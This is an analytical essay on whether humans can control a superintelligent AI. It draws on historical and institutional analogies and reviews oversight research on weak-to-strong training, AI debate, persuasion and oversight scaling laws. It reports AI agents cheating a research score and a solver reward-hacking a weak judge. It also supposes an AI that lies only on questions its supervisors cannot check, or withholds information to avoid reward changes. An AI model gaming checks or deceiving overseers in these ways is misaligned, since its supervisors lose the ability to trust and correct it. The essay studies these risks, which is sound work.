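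The mamluks had fewer of these ties, because their owners had taken them from their families and raised them apart from the people they would later rule, but they still needed food and grew old. An AI may have none of these reasons for restraint. Training on human writing might give it something like a shared upbringing, but it could learn how soldiers feel about their families without itself caring about anyone's family.

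Soldiers' ties to civilians also restrain governments. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers who had fired on a crowd one day mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within the week. A ruler with perfect control over an army of AIs would not have to fear a mutiny or a coup, so everyone else would have less protection from him. Developers could train AI soldiers to refuse orders to fire on peaceful crowds, but civilians would then depend on the AIs to recognise such orders and to refuse only the orders they should.

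## Constitutions, corporations and states

In many countries a citizen can sue the government and win, even though the government commands the police, the army and the tax office. Governments and large companies also know and can do more than any one person. They may be the best counterexample to Hinton's claim that a baby controlling its mother is the only precedent.

In *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, Bowkis (2025) replies to an earlier version of Hinton's remark by pointing to states and corporations. He counts them as agents with superhuman capabilities because they combine their members' skills and knowledge, and he thinks people have mostly steered such agents to their own benefit, though imperfectly. The economist Glen Weyl similarly says, "Superintelligence is already all around us," in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), and lists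 corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples.

### How clever organisations are

The reply works only if organisations exceed individuals in intelligence as well as size. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one without being ten times as clever. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) collects experiments comparing groups with individuals on mental tasks, and the groups mostly did better. In a 1932 study of logic puzzles, groups of four succeeded much more often than people working alone, and members seemed to help by rejecting one another's wrong suggestions. But in a 1952 study of a game like Twenty Questions, groups of four did no better than pairs, and in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

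A reader commenting on the AI Impacts article argues that corporations aren't superintelligences, because outsiders can see their mistakes. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that investors had noticed the problem long before. But an amateur who thinks a modern chess program has blundered is nearly always wrong. Organisations can do and know far more than individuals, but their advantage in judgement is much smaller. A citizen can usually understand what a ministry is doing once someone explains it, but may not be able to understand what a superintelligence is doing even with an explanation.

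### Setting one organisation against another

Bowkis cautions that individuals rarely restrain a state or a corporation directly. Instead, a few of them persuade a similarly powerful body to reward or punish it, as when governments impose sanctions on another state or the EU regulates social media companies. Bowkis admits that even this hasn't always worked.

In an essay on how people have controlled organisations, Rostcheck describes how American states once used charters to limit a company to a narrow purpose and a fixed term. A company formed to build a bridge had to dissolve when it finished. In the nineteenth century companies avoided these limits by using trusts, which lasted longer and had broader purposes, and some became monopolies. People then turned to labour unions and to the federal government, which broke up Standard Oil under the Sherman Antitrust Act.

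The charters were a kind of containment, and they failed because companies found a legal form, the trust, that the charters didn't cover. A capable AI would probably look for such gaps too. People had plenty of time to respond to the trusts. Standard Oil set up its trust in 1882, and the courts didn't break up the company until 1911.

Bowkis infers that developers should set AIs against each other, for example in debates before a human judge. But people could use the federal government against Standard Oil because they already had some control over the government through elections. To use one AI against another, they would similarly need some control over at least one of them.

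### Madison's design

In *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788, James Madison argued for building this kind of rivalry into a single government. He regarded elections as the main control on a government but thought it needed other precautions too. He wanted each branch to have a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the other branches or setting their pay. They should also have the means and a personal motive to resist encroachment by the other branches: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." For example, a vain senator who enjoys the Senate's power will defend it against the president, and the public benefits.

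James Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted to divide it into two houses and strengthen the president. But he doubted that an absolute presidential veto would be a safe or sufficient defence. In ordinary times a president might not be firm enough to use it, and in an emergency he might abuse it. An off-switch for AI has the same two weaknesses. The people in charge of it might hesitate to shut down a system that hospitals and banks relied on, or they might shut it down to hurt a rival.

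Madison's design is attractive for AI because it doesn't require officials to be virtuous, and developers can't yet verify an AI's motives. But the design depends on officials having different goals, and copies of one AI model may all have the same goals.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

A constitution is only a text, and a ruler with an army can ignore it. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that rulers respect limits only when it is in their interest, and that citizens therefore have to coordinate to defend their rights. Coordination is difficult because a breach usually hurts some citizens more than others.

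Suppose a country has two groups, northerners and southerners, and each group earns 8 a year (the numbers are invented). The ruler tries to seize 3 from the northerners. Resisting costs a group 1. If both groups resist, the ruler falls before he can take anything, but if only one does, he wins and takes the 3. In each cell below, the northerners' payoff comes first.

| | Southerners resist | Southerners stay out |
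|---|---|---|
| **Northerners resist** | 7 / 7 | 4 / 8 |
| **Northerners stay out** | 5 / 7 | 5 / 8 |

This year, the southerners do better by staying out, whatever the northerners do. The northerners can see this, so they give in and keep 5 rather than fight alone and keep 4.

The southerners may decide differently if they expect to be next. Suppose that if they stay out now, neither group will ever help the other again, and the ruler will rob one of them at random every year. The southerners would then lose 1.5 a year on average. Resisting now costs them 1 and prevents those losses, so with a discount factor $d$ it is worthwhile if

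$$\frac{1.5\,d}{1-d} \ge 1$$

which means if $d$ is at least 0.4. Even quite impatient southerners should help. If the ruler knows that they will, he has no reason to try, and nobody has to pay for resistance.

Both groups also need to see the same act as a breach. Suppose the ruler calls the seizure an emergency war tax, and the northerners don't know whether the southerners will believe him. If the northerners consider only this year, they should resist if they think the chance of the southerners joining them is more than one in three. A rule against taxes without a vote of parliament makes the southerners more likely to join, because people who disagree about the war can still agree on whether parliament voted. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) extends the idea to law in general. Ordinary people can punish offenders by refusing to deal with them, but only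 if they agree on what deserves punishment. Hadfield and Weingast therefore think law needs to be clear, stable and open.

A clever ruler would divide his subjects. If he took 3 from the northerners every year and gave 1 of it to the southerners, the southerners would get 9 instead of 8 and would have no selfish reason to resist, however patient they were. An AI could similarly offer one country or company a share of what it took from the others.

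The example also assumes that the two groups together can defeat the ruler. If he could beat both at once, joint resistance would leave the northerners with 4 and the southerners with 7, so each group would do better not to resist. Agreeing on what counts as a breach would no longer protect them.

### How well constitutions hold

The best-known evidence that rulers can bind themselves comes from England. The Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend them money and sometimes did not repay it. In the revolution of 1688–89, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and gained firmer control over taxes. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that these changes made the government's promises to lenders believable. According to PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, they stressed that a rule has quite different effects if the ruler can easily revise it.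 Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in 1731.

Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh challenged this account in 2006. They found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars, and moved together with Dutch rates. Britain also borrowed no more cheaply than some countries that protected property less well. Parliament may still have restrained the crown, but these findings suggest that lenders took a long time to trust that restraint, if it was what reassured them.

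*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* estimates that more than half of constitutions will not last 20 years. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton put the average at 19 years. They found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are detailed and easy to amend, and if many groups helped to draft them. A short-lived constitution isn't always a failure, though, because a country can replace its constitution and still restrain its rulers.

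The United States has one of the longest-lasting constitutions. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, conclude that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. The arrangement restrained politicians from harming groups whose support they needed, but enslaved people were not one of those groups. People who could neither help nor hurt an advanced AI might be in a similar position.

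In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg found that writing a right into a constitution often makes little difference to whether the government respects it. This was true of free speech and protection from torture. Constitutional rights to form unions and political parties and to practise a religion made more difference, which Chilton and Versteeg attribute to the organisations that use these rights and can fight for them. This fits Weingast's model, because a union has already solved much of its members' coordination problem.

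### Managers, contracts and unwritten terms

Shareholders own a company, but its managers usually know far more about it. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed the resulting losses. If a manager who owns the whole company spends £100 on a nicer office, he pays all of it. If he owns a tenth of the company, he pays £10 and the other shareholders pay £90, so he will probably spend more. The shareholders can pay to monitor him, and he can also pay to reassure them, for example by having an accountant check his books. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of these two expenses and whatever loss remains.

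Sensible shareholders stop paying for more auditing when another pound of it would save them less than a pound, and they accept the remaining loss. This is reasonable when the loss is money wasted on office furniture, but with an AI that could take over, it might include the company and the shareholders themselves.

A contract would remove the conflict if it specified the right reward for everything a manager might do in every situation, but nobody can write one, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Even a promise as specific as delivering 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. AI developers have the same trouble when they specify a reward. OpenAI once rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, and the boat went round in circles hitting targets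 instead of finishing the race.

The reasons for the gaps are similar too. People can't foresee every situation, and it takes effort to cover even the ones they foresee. Some terms can't be enforced, because a court can't verify them or no known training method can teach them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that developers should expect gaps in an AI's rewards and plan for them.

Contracts mostly work anyway, because law and custom supply the missing terms. A farmer knows without a written clause that nobody will pay for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can fill the gaps in its instructions in the same way. But knowing the unwritten terms doesn't guarantee that someone will keep to them. The farmer also has to consider that he wants to sell peas again next year and could end up in court. An AI might understand exactly what its developers meant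 and still pursue what they rewarded. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a powerful AI that expected someone to change its reward might withhold information to prevent the change.

In economic theory, a principal can sometimes solve the incentive problem completely by selling the project to the agent. The agent pays a lump sum and keeps whatever the project earns, so he has every reason to do it well. But the principal then has no say in the project, so this solution doesn't work for people who want to keep control of AI.

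### Organisations need people to obey them

States and companies act through people, who can refuse an order, leak it or go on strike. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in autumn 2026, after researchers had left the company and spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. OpenAI dismissed three employees that October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

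Companies can make it harder for staff to speak out, but they still need staff who know what the company is doing. An AI that worked through copies of itself would have no employees who could speak out.

Organisations also act at human speed. A government that wants to seize power has to hold meetings, draft orders and persuade officials, which gives its opponents time to organise. It needs human labour as well, so it can't easily do without the people it governs. AI Impacts adds that fences can limit where humans go but are less reliable against software, which can move from one machine to another.

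States and companies are therefore a counterexample to Hinton's claim, but much of people's control over them comes from the people inside them. This control may weaken before any AI becomes superintelligent, because a government that replaced its tax clerks or soldiers with AI would have fewer people who could refuse its orders.

### Can mandatory delays slow a superintelligence?

Institutions also restrain people by requiring permission before they act. A bank may require two signatures for a large transfer, no matter how clever the first signer is. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates how such chokepoints would affect a superintelligent agent.

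In the simulation, an agent looks for useful ideas among many useless ones and has to test each idea it picks. Its intelligence, $\beta$, is the chance that it goes straight to the best available idea. Otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction $r$ of the ideas are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is $\beta + (1-\beta)r$. A superintelligent agent with $\beta = 0.9$ is therefore faster than a regular agent with $\beta = 0.1$ by a factor of

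$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1\,r}{0.1 + 0.9\,r}$$

If one idea in ten is useful, the factor is about 4.8. It approaches its upper limit of 9 when useful ideas are very rare. Each test takes the same time for every agent. Even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time when the tests were slow physical experiments, compared with 9.4 when they were digital.

Luuk then made ten of the ideas chokepoints, which take extra time to authorise. In the digital version, this cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the regular one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Most of the effect arises because the same delay is a larger share of the faster agent's total time. For example, if a person needs 90 hours for a job and an AI needs 10, the AI is nine times as fast. If both must also wait 10 hours for approval, they need 100 and 20 hours, and the AI is only five times as fast.

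This is a sound argument for delays, but the numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. The limit of 9 comes from setting the regular agent's intelligence at 0.1. Setting it at 0.01 would raise the limit to 90. Luuk calls the simulation an illustration, not an empirical model of real AI systems, and it leaves out competition between developers. More importantly, the agent always waits for authorisation and doesn't forge a signature, bribe an official or find a way round the chokepoint.

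Luuk doubts that a superintelligence will always find a flaw that gives it access to a complex system's critical controls, because it would have to find the flaw, get what it needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do all this would depend on the system. Luuk accepts that if it always could, restricting control would ultimately be futile and only alignment could help. Luuk is more worried about purely digital systems, where an AI could act before people noticed, and recommends safeguards such as physical keys and approval by several people. Commercial pressure works against such safeguards, because each approval delays paying customers.

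### Checks on AI developers in 2026

Several measures from 2026 are meant to restrain the companies that build AI, and they affect the AI mainly through those companies' actions. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: controls that monitor models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and that President Trump called it "morally binding".

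CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for their board committees to meet by then. The companies face antitrust suits over their alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and Crowell & Moring warn that the accord's regular meetings to set standards may raise similar concerns. Antitrust law, which once helped people to restrain companies, could therefore hinder this attempt at self-restraint.

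Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, says that the company has begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the team's six researchers have company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it may ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data. They may say publicly whether they think a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

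OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access.

Evaluators inside a company can find problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the problem behind the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators also need to see whether a company's monitoring covers all the places where it uses a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is one of the organisations that want to do the work, but its argument is convincing.

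Madison thought that judges who depended on the legislature for their salaries would be independent in name only. By the same reasoning, it matters who pays the evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess, but CNBC reports that it's still undecided how they will be funded. Anthropic also wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, but an AI that could deceive Anthropic might deceive even well-funded evaluators.

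The EU's AI Act relies on law instead of promises. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models from August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to withdraw one from the market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are a serious threat to a company that wants to keep its money and European customers, but they would not deter an AI that wanted neither. A company can also withdraw a model only while it controls every copy.

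## Experiments in which weaker supervisors judge or train stronger AI

METR's researchers have to judge systems that could come to understand the work better than they do, even if they have laptops and desks inside Anthropic. How well they can manage that probably depends on how large the gap is. Animals and history provide little evidence about this, because nobody can repeat a case like that of al-Salih's mamluks in 1250 with a larger gap in ability. AI researchers can come close to this by pairing a weak model with a slightly stronger one, then with a much stronger one, and measuring how well the weak model supervises each.

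Researchers call the general aim scalable oversight, because the supervision should keep working as the AI improves. There are two main approaches. Supervisors can accept that they will make mistakes and hope that the strong AI learns the right thing anyway, or they can get help from other AIs to make fewer mistakes.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

Developers train chatbots largely on human judgement. People compare answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind they prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, and they may not be able to if an AI writes a million lines of complicated code.

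At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by putting a small AI model in the human supervisor's place. They first trained the small model on the correct answers to a task, such as deciding whether a review is favourable. It then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and they trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure of success is the share of the gap recovered:

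$$\frac{\text{result with weak labels} - \text{weak model's result}}{\text{result with correct labels} - \text{weak model's result}}$$

Suppose the small model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the large model is right 80 per cent of the time when trained on correct labels and 74 per cent when trained on the small model's labels. The large model has then recovered 14 of the 20 points, or 70 per cent of the gap. If it had copied the small model's answers, it would have scored 60 per cent and recovered none of the gap.

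A student can beat its teacher because it may already know most of what it needs. Suppose a beginner in French sorts a hundred sentences into correct and incorrect, makes some mistakes, and shows the piles to a Parisian. She will soon see that he is trying to separate good French from bad, and can then sort new sentences better than he can. But if he has misplaced every sentence that uses the subjunctive, she may conclude that he wants them sorted that way.

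The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, and stronger students generally recovered more. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 per cent when the gap was small but almost nothing with the weakest teachers, and a stronger student recovered less from the same teacher. The third task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap, and almost never more than 20. This is the most worrying result, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

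Burns and colleagues also tried some remedies. One rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when its teacher disagrees. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. Another uses a chain of models, in which a small model teaches a medium one, which then teaches a large one. This helped with chess but made little difference to the language tasks and none to predicting people's preferences.

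The first remedy, letting a confident student overrule its teacher, is an odd way to keep control. When the task is to judge whether a review is favourable, overruling the teacher usually just makes the student more accurate. But if the labels express what people want done with their savings, the student might overrule them because it has found a mistake, or because it has replaced people's wishes with its own judgement of what is good for them. Its confidence would look the same in both cases.

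Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for future AI. Their students had no special practice at imitating small models, whereas a future AI trained on human writing would be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. It might therefore learn to give its supervisors the answers they would have given themselves. The students had also been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, and knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to draw out.

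### When more teaching makes things worse

When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen every label once. Several later papers help to explain this. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) suggests that a shortage of labels can protect the student from its teacher's mistakes. In a simple mathematical model, a student with 1,000 adjustable numbers and 100 labels can change in only 100 independent ways, so it can't reproduce its teacher exactly. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited labels should end up copying its teacher perfectly, including the mistakes.

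The student also has to be good before the teaching starts. In simulations for *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student overtook its teacher quickly if it was well prepared and never if it was poorly prepared. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the teacher also needs to be fairly good, and that the student shouldn't train on the teacher's labels for too long. The most pessimistic of these papers, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), finds that in its mathematical framework, training on weak labels doesn't reliably lead to the right answer, however much data there is.

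People who supervised a much more capable AI in this way would therefore have to stop training at the right moment. In the OpenAI experiments, stopping at the best moment added about 15 percentage points to the share recovered on language tasks, compared with training to the end. But the researchers could find that moment only by checking the student against the correct answers, and people would need this method for a superintelligence only if they didn't have those answers.

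In 2026 researchers at Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of the researchers first spent seven days improving four earlier methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap on a task about which chatbot replies people prefer. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 97 per cent. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per hour of an agent's work.

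That is a huge improvement, but it did not generalize well. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but not programming. When the team tried a third method with Claude Sonnet 4 and the company's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Both models in the original test were small, and the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which may have inflated the result.

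The agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could score well without using the weak teacher. On the programming task, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right. Wen and colleagues had tried hard to remove such shortcuts. They think AI can already do this kind of research if people can score the results, and that the difficult part is now designing the score. The weaker party would then design tests that the stronger party can't cheat on, instead of doing the research itself.

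### Two AIs argue before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for supervisors to make fewer mistakes. Two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides between them. Bowkis recommends this kind of adversarial check.

Supporters of debate expect the honest side to win because defending a lie should be harder than exposing it. Suppose a woman wants to know whether she can knock down her kitchen wall. One AI tells her that the wall carries no weight. The other replies that a beam rests on it, and tells her where to drill a small hole to see it. She can check this without knowing any engineering. The first AI now has to explain the beam away, and each new explanation gives its opponent something else to check.

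*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that AI models were more persuasive when they defended positions they seemed to believe. However, they could produce better and more elaborate arguments for the opposite side, so a judge impressed by clever arguments might still choose wrongly.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge can question that AI. In the tests, the consultant typically argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

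Khan and colleagues reported the best-known early success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their debaters could read and quote from a text that the judges couldn't see, and a tool verified the quotations for the judges. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges' verdicts became more accurate, because the arguments for the right answer improved more than those for the wrong one.

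But these judges were weaker only because they had less information, like the car owner who hasn't seen inside the gearbox but could understand the problem if the mechanic showed her the broken part. A genuine quotation helps a judge who hasn't read the text, but it helps much less if the judge can't follow the reasoning, which is the gap that matters with a superintelligence.

Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). On tasks without a hidden text, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering the question themselves. But when the AIs could choose which answer to defend, judges were less likely to accept a debater's choice than a consultant's, so training on verdicts from debates should reinforce fewer mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps a weak judge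 reward a stronger model's answers correctly only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### People and machines as judges

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published a larger test with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They collected 507 judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

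Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 51 to 49 per cent. This is good evidence that an opponent makes a difference, but 58 per cent isn't much better than chance, and just over half of the gain only brought the judges up to 50 per cent. Carro and colleagues also believe that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 51 to 58 per cent, but that rise wasn't statistically significant in their own test. Groups did better than individuals, and accuracy rose from 46 to 65 per cent when several people voted and their votes had different weights.

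AI judges gained much less. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though this might be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In panels of similar judges, an outnumbered judge switched to the majority's answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The pattern was reversed in panels of different models, which is another reason not to rely on copies of the same model.

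People are too slow to judge every answer in training, so developers would like a weaker AI to do it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what happens when an AI trains for a long time against such a judge. One model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model, which never changed, decided whether each solution was right. Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

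The researchers then added a critic, a second role for the same model, which won whenever the solver lost. The judge now remained about as good at telling right from wrong, and the solver's accuracy no longer collapsed. At its best the solver got 74.7 per cent of new problems right, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when it trained on correct answers. Debate had therefore recovered 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points, or 45 per cent. (This isn't quite the measure that the OpenAI team used, because it starts from the solver's best result without a critic and not from the judge's own ability.)

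The two points matter less than the stability, since developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. In early trials, though, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words solved this. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them, but admit that a short limit also prevents the critic from explaining difficult points. When they made the judge weaker, the solver learned to fool it sooner, though an extra round of debate made up for this.

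### How easily AI persuades people

If long-winded critics can fool an AI judge, people may be at risk too. A preprint from June 2026 compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Its later version, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 18,978 written conversations. In the first, members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them.

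The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had voted on the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. The debaters shifted people's opinions by about 8 points, while AI shifted opinions by about 13. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4 points. In the last experiment, people gave about 7p more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to professional fundraisers than after a neutral chat, and 21p more after talking to AI.

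AI seems to win mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with the coached debaters. These limits cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

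People could hardly tell when the claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that it had lied or made things up. This is evidence against consultancy, and against supervising an AI by asking it to explain itself. It is weaker evidence against debate, because each debater faces an equally persuasive opponent who can point out false claims. The participants' task also differed from a judge's, since they were giving opinions on policies, which have no correct answer, and nobody had asked them to look for errors.

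Professional judges might do better, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that even trained judges let irrelevant numbers influence them and make mistakes with statistics. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on people's views had shrunk from about 13 points to 2. But a supervisor's verdict goes into an AI's training straight away, so it would help little if she later changed her mind.

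Word limits restrained both the critic at DeepMind and the persuader in Britain, and a weaker party can easily impose them. They remove an AI's advantage in writing speed, but not any advantage it might have in choosing its twelve claims.

### Success rates at a measured gap

Most of these experiments compare a few pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to find out how the overseer's chance of success changes with the size of the gap. They set an overseer, the Guard, against a usually stronger AI, the Houdini, in four games. To measure ability they used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard has a rating of $E_G$ at a game and the Houdini $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

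$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. Each model also has a general rating, from a website where people vote on which of two AI models gave the better answer. The researchers fitted lines relating this general rating to skill in each role, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the first Guard's.

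| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent, the highest in the table, is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other games, a random player would hardly ever win. The estimated success rates fall further as the gap between supervisor and AI grows.

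Some of the lines are more encouraging. In Debate, cleverer judges did better, while cleverer debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini gained more from being clever. Cleverer models were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

These figures already assume the best use of a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard has no natural advantage and faces a gap of 400 points. A single step succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24 per cent of the time, so the whole chain succeeds only 6 per cent of the time. Now suppose the game favours the Guard by 400 points, as it might if faults were much easier to find than to hide. A single step succeeds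 50 per cent of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 58 per cent of the time. A chain therefore helps only if the game already favours the overseer.

Such a chain would also have to work again for each new generation of AI. Engels and colleagues calculate a "half-life" for control, like that of radioactive material. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of failing disastrously and developers made two attempts a year, people would have an even chance of losing control within about three years and four months. The half-life expresses Yampolskiy's worry about constant risk as a quantity that researchers could try to measure and improve.

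The measurements are still rough, because people's votes on chatbot answers are an imperfect guide to intelligence and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. A 400-point gap may also be small compared with a superintelligence's lead over its supervisors. The best chess programs are rated roughly 2,000 points above a good club player, who by the same formula would win about one game in 100,000 against them.

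### A student that wants its teacher to fail

Most of the strong models in these experiments weren't trying to defeat their supervisors. The students at OpenAI had nothing to gain from their teachers' mistakes. Debaters argued for false answers and Houdinis hid faults because researchers had told them to. Engels and colleagues say it would be more realistic to train models to work against their overseers over time, but they couldn't do this with many of the models they tested because companies own them.

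Kenton and colleagues instructed some of their models to misbehave, and found that the rewards for winning the debate overcame the instruction. This is only modestly reassuring, because an instruction is easy to override when the model has no other reason to follow it. An AI with a lasting aim of its own might collect the rewards during training and keep the aim.

The experimenters also knew the right answers and understood the task better than either model. They watched both models and could discard any method that failed, so in a sense the weak model was never in charge. With a superintelligence, nobody could train the comparison copy on correct answers, so nobody could calculate what share of the gap a method had recovered.

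Supervisors could still test an AI on questions they can check and hope it behaves the same way on the rest. This is reasonable if the AI is merely mistaken, because its mistakes will probably appear in both groups. But an AI that wanted to deceive them could answer the checkable questions honestly and lie on the others, as in Hinton's "Volkswagen effect".

Even a fair sample of questions might not reveal the danger. An AI could answer 999 of 1,000 questions correctly and lie only about whether a program it wrote is safe to run on the company's servers. It would score 99.9 per cent, better than any student in these experiments, and its supervisors would probably run the program.

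## Containment of animals, prisoners, pathogens and AI agents

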